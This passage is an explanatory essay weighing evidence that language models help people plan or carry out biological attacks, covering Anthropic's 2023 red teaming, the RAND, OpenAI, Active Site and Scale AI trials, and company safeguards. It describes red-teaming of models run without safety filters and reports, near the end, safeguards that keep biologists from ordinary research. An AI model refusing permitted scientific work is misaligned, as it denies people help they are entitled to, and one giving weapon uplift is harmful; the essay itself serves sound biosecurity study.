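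Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, and declined to criticise other companies. But he thought a fixed list of requirements was less important than being able to change the tests. A company could run a test in good faith, he said, and later find that it had not measured what everyone thought it did. In biology, what mattered most had been bringing in world experts and concentrating on a few things, but in other fields it might be something else. He asked the senators to imagine regulating aircraft a few years after they were invented, when engineers were still learning what made planes crash. Rules written then would need a way to incorporate new discoveries.

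This is a good argument against writing the details of a test into a statute, because Congress might take years to correct a mistake. Amodei said he did not know the best way to build such a system. An agency that is free to improve a test can also weaken it, and Blumenthal had warned earlier that afternoon about regulators who end up serving the industry.

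## What evidence lay behind the warning in 2023?

Amodei's warning rested mainly on one study, in which outside experts questioned Anthropic's model about biology for more than 150 hours. Anthropic published its conclusions but almost none of the data. The study did not measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's ability to plan or carry out a biological attack compared with working without it. OpenAI and RAND, a policy research organisation, published the first controlled tests of uplift in January 2024. Neither found a statistically significant effect, but both were small enough to miss a moderate one.

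### Questioning the model

Anthropic described its study in a blog post on 26 July 2023, the day after the hearing. The experts and Anthropic's staff first worked out what kinds of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine them, and how accurate the answers would need to be. The experts then questioned the model through a private interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public version. The work took six months, but 150 hours is about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

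The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, infrequently in most of the areas the experts studied but more often in others. Larger models appeared to do better. Anthropic concluded that an LLM without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with using the internet alone, and could enable some tasks they otherwise couldn't do. It thought both effects were "likely small today" but growing fast. Amodei's written testimony does not include that estimate of their size, although he did tell the senators that the model's help was incomplete and unreliable.

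The post does not give the number of questions the experts asked or how often the model got them right. It also lists a comparison between LLMs and a search engine among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run. So the company's claim that its model could help more than the internet relied on the judgement of people who had seen the answers. Biosecurity specialists should have a fair idea of what is available online, but they can be wrong. When OpenAI ran its own study a few months later, its researchers found more dangerous material on the open internet than they had expected.

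### What the testers found

The fullest public account of this kind of testing came from Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic had hired Gryphon to do the 150 hours of red teaming, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). On 6 December 2023, Casagrande took part in a Senate forum on AI at Senator Chuck Schumer's invitation. His written evidence, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), covers work for several developers and does not always make clear which company's model produced which result.

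Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might hold back someone trying to make a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because an LLM can give a different answer each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and nearly always got a few of the critical ones right.

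"At least some of the time" matters because Anthropic had pointed out that doing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information in a row. Suppose a task depends on ten answers, and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy the figure is 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90. A user who can spot wrong answers will do better than this, but a novice lacks the expertise to spot them. This is why a fairly small improvement in reliability could worry the testers so much.

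Casagrande had some evidence that reliability was improving. With the developers' help, his team tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. This partly fills a gap in Amodei's testimony, which gave a trend for computing power but none for ability in biology. Casagrande thought that a year earlier his team would probably have called the risk low, and that a year later, models able to give real help might already exist. Like Amodei, he was extrapolating from a short period, but he was extrapolating ability in biology, which is the relevant quantity.

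Testing by experts shows what a knowledgeable person can get out of a model, but not whether a novice would ask the same questions, recognise the correct answers or be able to act on them. Casagrande wrote that red teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge a model provided was enough to enable an attack, or whether an LLM was a better source than a search engine or a library. There was no comparison large enough to answer the second question, which he called a major shortcoming of the work so far.

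Alexander Titus, another participant in the forum and a former head of biotechnology at the Department of Defense, had been asking about the same gap. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (Titus, 2023), he reported speaking to many people who were red teaming models for biological risks. He accepted their finding that LLMs could pull together information useful for causing harm. Each time, he asked how much of that information was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had checked.

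Kaplan (2023), who represented Anthropic at the forum, said twice in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the company did not believe the systems then available posed "an imminent concern". This was consistent with Amodei's testimony in July, which was mostly about the systems of 2025 and 2026. For the same reason, a test of 2023 models, however good, could not have refuted him.

### The dispute over secrecy

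Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, but Amodei was using the results to argue for new laws, and most of the people those laws would affect could not check the results. When Semafor asked about the findings in November 2023, Anthropic declined to comment further.

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn argued against this in *Propaganda or Science*, a late 2023 post about the evidence cited in a policy paper on open-weight models. The blogger thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the paper but still not good enough, because they gave a conclusion without the observations behind it. Readers could not tell what a "small" effect meant, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. The blogger conceded that the statements were "more than zero evidence", but compared them to hearing something from a person who seemed smart.

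The blogger also complained that no one outside Anthropic could see the data. This was an exaggeration, since Gryphon's staff had done the testing. Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and it said it was sharing its findings with other AI developers. Amodei also offered senators a private briefing, which is how Congress often handles sensitive evidence. The offer is a reasonable answer to the charge that the company was asking lawmakers to act on its word alone.

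A senator at a briefing can ask questions, but is unlikely to know enough biology to notice a flaw in a study, and may hear only the company's account of it. The specialists most likely to find the flaw might not attend.

In the comments below *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose papers the post had criticised, defended keeping some evidence private. The commenter wrote that people in the field often know of examples they think would be dangerous to share, so their public arguments look weaker than their actual reasons. But the commenter admitted that someone could misread a secret example, and that secrecy would make the mistake harder to catch. The blogger replied that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", for example by stating what would prove it wrong and paying trusted critics to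 examine its work.

Both sides had a point, but it was possible to withhold dangerous details and still publish some of the evidence. RAND and OpenAI later withheld their most sensitive material but published the number of participants, how experts scored them and the average scores. Casagrande's statement gave senators some information of this kind. Anthropic could probably have published its error rates in 2023 without revealing any dangerous answers.

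### RAND's test of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether an LLM helped people produce a written plan for an attack. RAND, which published the study, was not sceptical of the risk. Amodei had cited its chief executive, Jason Matheny, as having raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023.

In the main experiment, twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had one of two LLMs, which RAND did not name. Most teams included someone with biology experience. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

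RAND combined the biology and security scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, compared with 5 from an ordinary average. This makes sense because excellence in one half of a weapon plan cannot make up for failure in the other.

Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with an LLM scored 3.30. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent. None of the plans came close to the 7 points that counted as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

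Because there were so few teams, the result is compatible with a range of real effects. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit from these models, and even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan well short of satisfactory. But if the true benefit had been a whole point, a test of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

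The teams also differed from one another far more than the two conditions did. Among those with an LLM, scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. RAND added three more teams to one scenario to investigate. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or LLMs, and they came last and third from last of all fifteen, although they had an LLM. The third was expert in using LLMs and came first, with 5.24. Mouton and colleagues examined this team's chat records and attributed its success in biology to careful reading of scientific papers, so its score may not show that skilled users get more from a model. Fewer experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

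The models' frequent refusals were a further difficulty. One of the two refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more questions, but its users lost time checking its answers. The experiment therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. That was a sensible way to test products on sale in the summer of 2023, but Amodei's forecast concerned what AI could do without safeguards.

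In a December statement, Casagrande, whose firm had collaborated with RAND, told the senators that teams with an LLM had done significantly better on one part of the plan and no differently on the other, though he called the finding preliminary. His account was more worrying than RAND's final report in January, which presented the overall result as no significant difference.

### OpenAI's test of experts and students

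OpenAI used more people than RAND and gave them much less time. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, which removed the problem RAND had encountered.

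Each person worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon had written the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Answers written with GPT-4 were also slightly more complete, by 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make people faster or lead them to more original answers.

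None of these differences was statistically significant, but this depended on how OpenAI analysed them. Researchers who run many tests on the same data will probably get a few "significant" results by luck. OpenAI allowed for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. The trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If OpenAI counted every combination, the threshold for each of the 50 tests would be 0.1 per cent.

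According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. Some critics thought it should have done so, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their case was reasonable, because the correction for multiple tests protects against false alarms, and OpenAI had designed the trial as an early warning, where missing a real danger is the worse mistake. OpenAI itself said as much, and interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals might help experts find information. But the correction is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the one test that gives a positive result.

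The trial's size also limited what it could detect, since each comparison was between about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without. At the ordinary significance threshold, a comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the average person with the model outscores roughly three quarters of the people without it. At the stricter threshold for 50 tests, that rises to nearly nine tenths. The trial could probably have ruled out an effect that large, but not the modest gains it observed, and nobody knew whether gains of that size would matter in practice.

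The scoring made the averages harder to interpret. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one mistake at the start could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. He also noted that OpenAI, which could test a version of its model without refusals, was assessing its own product. Outside researchers such as those at RAND are more independent, but they may not be able to get such a version.

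These two trials were less independent of Anthropic's study than they look. Gryphon had red teamed models for Anthropic, worked with RAND, and written and marked OpenAI's tasks, and Casagrande is one of the OpenAI study's authors. Much of the early evidence therefore depended on one firm's view of which knowledge was dangerous. This is not evidence of bias, since his firm's work helped to produce two null results that did little to support his own warnings. Both trials also tested models that are now far out of date, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a clear benefit from newer models in a similar planning exercise.

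### Was knowledge the real barrier?

Many critics thought Amodei was worrying about the wrong obstacle. In a post, 1a3orn set two tests for any claim that LLMs make biological weapons easier to produce. The model has to provide something people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of it has to be a large part of what stops them. 1a3orn illustrated the second test with atomic bombs. The physics is in textbooks, but refined uranium is very hard to get, so governments control the uranium rather than the textbooks.

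OpenAI's trial gave these critics some support. Its researchers concluded that dangerous biological information was fairly easy to find without AI. Since bioterrorism had still been rare, they thought a lack of laboratory access or training in the relevant science was the more likely obstacle. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. These figures don't show why there were so few biological attacks. Some groups may have lacked the knowledge, and most probably never wanted such a weapon.

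Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed scientists who once worked on the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Semafor that the work had needed different, highly trained specialists at each step, and that AI could not replace the practical wisdom people gain in a laboratory. She said tacit knowledge is especially important in biology because the raw material is so fragile. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thought fears of AI catastrophe were overblown, made a similar argument to the Senate forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He observed that ChatGPT will give sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal, but that winning one is still very hard.

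Amodei had answered part of this objection in advance by saying that some of the knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore agreed that reading was not enough, but disagreed about whether a model trained largely on text could supply the rest. Casagrande thought it might. He told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" in science and were developing extremely fast. In his statement to the Senate, he wrote that a colleague with postdoctoral experience had found some of the models' advice to be at postdoctoral level.

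Others replied that the critics were attacking a claim about existing models when the worry was about future ones. One commenter on 1a3orn's post gave the example of building a web application, where everything a beginner needs to know is online, but asking ChatGPT is much quicker than spending hours learning it. This answers the point about public information well, because a tutor can be useful without revealing anything secret. It answers the point about tacit knowledge less well, because a laboratory experiment, unlike a web application, does not consist entirely of text.

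The argument has continued since. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The trials of early 2024 could not settle whether an LLM can make up for missing practical skill, because their participants only had to write things down. To test that, researchers would have to watch beginners work in a laboratory.

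## Do experiments show that AI helps untrained people?

LLMs help untrained people a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but it is less clear that they help much in a laboratory. In a 2025 trial of 153 people, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, though they tended to get a little further before they failed.

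### What a test score leaves out

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent and the virologists 22.1 per cent.

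Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test. Random guessing would get a question with four statements right about once in 16 tries, and one with ten statements about once in a thousand. So o3 did very well by human standards, even though it got more than half the questions wrong.

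AI companies could once cite poor results on biology tests as evidence that their models were safe. If a model knows less than the experts, it probably can't turn a beginner into one. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that knows more than the experts may or may not be able to pass its knowledge on to a beginner.

The test has the same limitation as the expert red teaming of 2023, since specialists wrote the questions and knew which details to include. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, or even that it has failed. The AI's advice may be excellent, but the novice still has to understand it and carry it out.

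### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much practical use these models are to beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, ran the eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main kinds of work involved. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so many knew some biology even though they were beginners in the laboratory.

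Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to a group that had only the internet, and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, which should have reduced the refusals that complicated RAND's 2024 study. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

Participants then worked alone, for up to 39 sessions of four hours each, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to work out which of the available materials they needed. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not email or message anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

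Three of the five tasks were the core of the trial. They used low-risk materials, but together they required skills needed to produce a virus. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine successful people in the AI group about 76 per cent of the time.

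### What nine successes can establish

A gap of one person is too small to show that AI made anyone worse. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have led six to five, which would have been about equally weak evidence that AI helped.

The main result is consistent with people with AI being only a quarter as likely to succeed as people without it, or more than two and a half times as likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the benefit to be significant on the trial's statistical test.

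Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, many more than actually did. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so they would probably have missed a real doubling.

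The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, which many specialists had expected. Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At 27 per cent, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Only four did, and a shortfall that big is very unlikely to be bad luck.

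The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters expected 8 and 16 per cent, which was closer but still too optimistic about AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before respondents saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Most of them evidently thought the risk depended on much more than what novices could do in eight weeks.

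### Signs of a smaller benefit

Counting only the people who finished all three core tasks ignores partial progress, since someone who nearly finished counts the same as someone who gave up in the first week. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 69 per cent of the AI group completed, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of statistical significance). People with AI also completed that task about six days sooner.

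Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on that task was statistically significant, at 80 per cent against 63 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who kept attending were not a random sample of those who started, and because this was one of several comparisons.

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry over into later steps.

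After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to make better use of the data. Their best estimate was that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated chance of at least some benefit was about 85 per cent. AI therefore probably helped, though probably only modestly.

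The upper limit of 2.62 is perhaps the study's most useful number for policymakers, but it is easy to overstate. It applies to an average novice using mid-2025 models on a single task. It is also a ratio, so the number of additional successes depends on how many people would succeed without AI. If 5 in 100 would, multiplying by 2.62 gives about 13, and if 30 would, it gives nearly 79.

The trial was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to join them into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people questions. The trial therefore compares two groups of beginners fairly, but it does not measure how likely either group would be to make a weapon.

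The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind judging would also have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

### Why tasks on a screen give a different answer

Eight days after Hong and colleagues finished their paper, Zhang and colleagues published a study with a much more striking result. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest.

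In the study, ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. A second group of 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without LLMs. Participants with LLM access could consult several models and compare the models' answers.

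The paper reports that novices with LLMs were "4.16 times more accurate", with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is roughly three and a half times as high, but the novices still got most answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 27.7 per cent and novices without them scored 5.1 per cent, which is about what someone might get by guessing at the shorter questions. Experts without LLMs scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices could often take longer, so these results do not show that a novice with an LLM is as capable as a virologist.

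The models often did better on their own than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. The main exception was a general test on which novices using models outscored even the best model working alone. But a few participants had found some of that test's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

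Zhang and colleagues mention another exception. On one long task, the novices with LLMs scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers suspect this removed most of the LLMs' advantage, because participants no longer needed help finding the right source.

The two studies are compatible. A novice can complete a computer-based task by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the two studies, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It adds that neither study covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or automated equipment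 do the physical work.

The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people did most of the written tests, and everyone knew whether they were using AI, which can affect how hard people try. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of those with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and they take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly worked. The figure is worrying, but many of the questions were standard test questions that a model might reasonably answer, so it does not show how the same models would respond to someone openly planning an attack.

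### Smaller trials and the wider record

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico came before both of these. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to carry out a common, harmless procedure over about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

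With ten people, luck alone would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about one time in four. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck. They treat the numbers as a trial run, and argue that studies like this should focus on observing how people use AI rather than on reaching statistical significance. They observed, for example, that a model used in an early version of the study, which could see and speak, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

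The UK government has reported larger benefits. Its AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure as those using only the internet. Writing a plan is closer to the tasks in the Scale AI study than to the work at Active Site, and the effect is similar in size to the one in the Scale AI study.

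Transformer adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, since four novices succeeded there with AI and five without it.

Anthropic ran several controlled trials of its models in 2025. Novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote somewhat better plans for a biological attack than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues call the benefit in the trials of that model and its successor, Claude 4, notable, and point out that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Later in the year, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology exercise as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists with a model earned 64 per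 cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for those without. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the biologists' plans was fully workable.

| Trial | Who took part | Kind of task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 |
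| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | Accuracy just over 17 per cent, against about 5 per cent |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Written | Scores 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 participants, biologists with doctorates | Written | 64 per cent of marks, against 37 per cent |

By mid-2026, researchers had published about eleven trials that compared people with and without LLMs, including the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI. The benefit is mostly larger in the recent written and computer-based trials than in the early ones, which is consistent with the models having improved. But in a small exercise that the biologist Kevin Esvelt ran in 2025, people with graduate training in biology did slightly worse with LLMs, partly because the models gave them misleading information.

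Chan and colleagues reviewed this literature in September 2026 and concluded that AI helps mainly with digital work and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier. They also warned against comparing effect sizes across studies. A fivefold improvement in writing plans and a 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory work measure different things, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

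### Were the models already out of date?

While the Active Site trial was running, AI companies launched four new frontier models. The researchers gave participants some of them, but GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the models it mainly tested were already old. This is a common and fair complaint about such trials, since people read them to learn about the models they can use today.

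In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published some evidence that it matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how the team reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions less well. Some people who appeared to have failed for lack of practical skill had been following bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial might find a larger benefit.

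Their analysis weakens the case that tacit knowledge was the only obstacle, but it does not show how many people would have succeeded with better advice. Some might still have failed for other reasons, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Few of the people with only the internet finished either, even though they had no LLM to mislead them.

Newer models still have trouble with parts of laboratory science. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five of them the records of real experiments and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the scientists had decided. They were good at interpreting earlier results and did better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when it was needed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle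 everyday wet-lab science* (2026) says that existing tests tend to use tidy images from published papers and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the Active Site trial with newer models. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These small increases are hard to reconcile with how quickly models have improved on tests. But the forecasters had just badly overestimated the AI group's success in the first trial, and may have overcorrected.

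The METR essay, by a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, suggests running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests on each new model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which the essay argues is comparable to the cost of building a good set of test questions. Finding people able to run such trials is harder than finding the money, since this one took four people more than a year. Results from twice-yearly trials would still be slightly out of date when published, but much less so than results from a single trial that people cite for years.

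### Did the novices use AI badly?

Many participants in the Active Site trial did not get as much help from the models as they might have. Two fifths of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment can be much more informative than a beginner's description. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

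If poor technique was the problem, the trial underestimated what a more skilful user could do. The Scale AI study supports this, because its novices often scored lower than the models they used. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A determined person with months to practise might learn to use AI much more effectively than a student who had four hours of training.

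On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, however, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed, and neither were people who uploaded more pictures. Deferring to a model is also riskier in a laboratory than in a quiz, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong instruction in a laboratory can waste a week, and the novice may never find out which instruction it was.

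An ideal user may not be the right person to study. Someone planning an attack might be highly motivated, or might be disorganised and impatient like many of the people in the trial. A trial of ordinary novices is reasonable evidence of how much AI helps most people, but weaker evidence of how much it helps the unusually capable few, who matter more when a single success could be a disaster.

A related argument is that the physical skills were never much of a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (SecureBio, October 2026), argues that "tacit knowledge" is a loose term for many kinds of know-how, some of it basic, and that relying on people's inexperience for security would be a mistake. The Active Site trial offers some support for this. One task that supposedly depended on skills learned from a mentor turned out to be fairly easy, and more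 than half the novices managed it with only the internet. However, more than four fifths of both groups failed the other two core tasks, so inexperience, bad advice or lack of time still stopped most people.

### Does help for trained people matter more?

Most of the public argument has been about novices, but some critics think they are the wrong people to worry about. Someone with a biology degree knows what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so a model should become useful to that person well before it is useful to a beginner. By the time a trial of novices showed a large effect, trained people might have been benefiting for years.

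Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect people with some university training to gain more than complete novices. They expect scientists in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists to gain mostly speed and help with troubleshooting. Amodei's phrase "many more actors" covers all these people.

Critics can also point to two past cases in which the people implicated already had much of the necessary training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its biological weapons had graduate degrees, and American investigators blamed the deadly anthrax letters of 2001 on a government biodefence scientist.

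The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able to. In a country of 340 million people, that would be 340 people. If 200,000 people in the country have doctorates in biology, an average of only 0.2 of them would be willing to attack. For the two groups to present the same danger, a willing biologist would have to be 1,700 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice.

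That ratio is possible if a novice's chance of success is very small. If it is one in a million, for example, a biologist needs only a chance of about one in 600 for the danger to be equal. The calculation also assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to want to carry out an attack, and there are too few cases to check this. It is probably more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for settling it. People will worry about trained attackers if they think a novice's chance is close to zero, and about novices if they think AI could raise that chance to a noticeable level.

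The evidence on trained people is thin. Anthropic's trials suggest that AI helps them substantially with written work, and OpenAI's 2024 study hinted at something similar. The benefit appears smaller in ordinary research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists were using AI heavily but that it helped them less in the laboratory.

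By mid-2026 there appeared to be no published trial that had measured uplift among trained biologists in a laboratory. METR's essay explains some of the difficulty. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so two small groups of them might be unequal from the start. To get around this, researchers could have each biologist do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. The tasks could be harmless, but researchers would need enough biologists willing to spend several weeks on them.

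## What have AI companies found in their own models, and how do they guard them?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its strongest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025, it had said only that it could no longer rule out such help, and OpenAI said much the same about one of its products two months later. Both companies added stronger safeguards. Anthropic's have stopped some worrying requests, but they have also kept many biologists from using its best model for ordinary research.

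### How a capability threshold works

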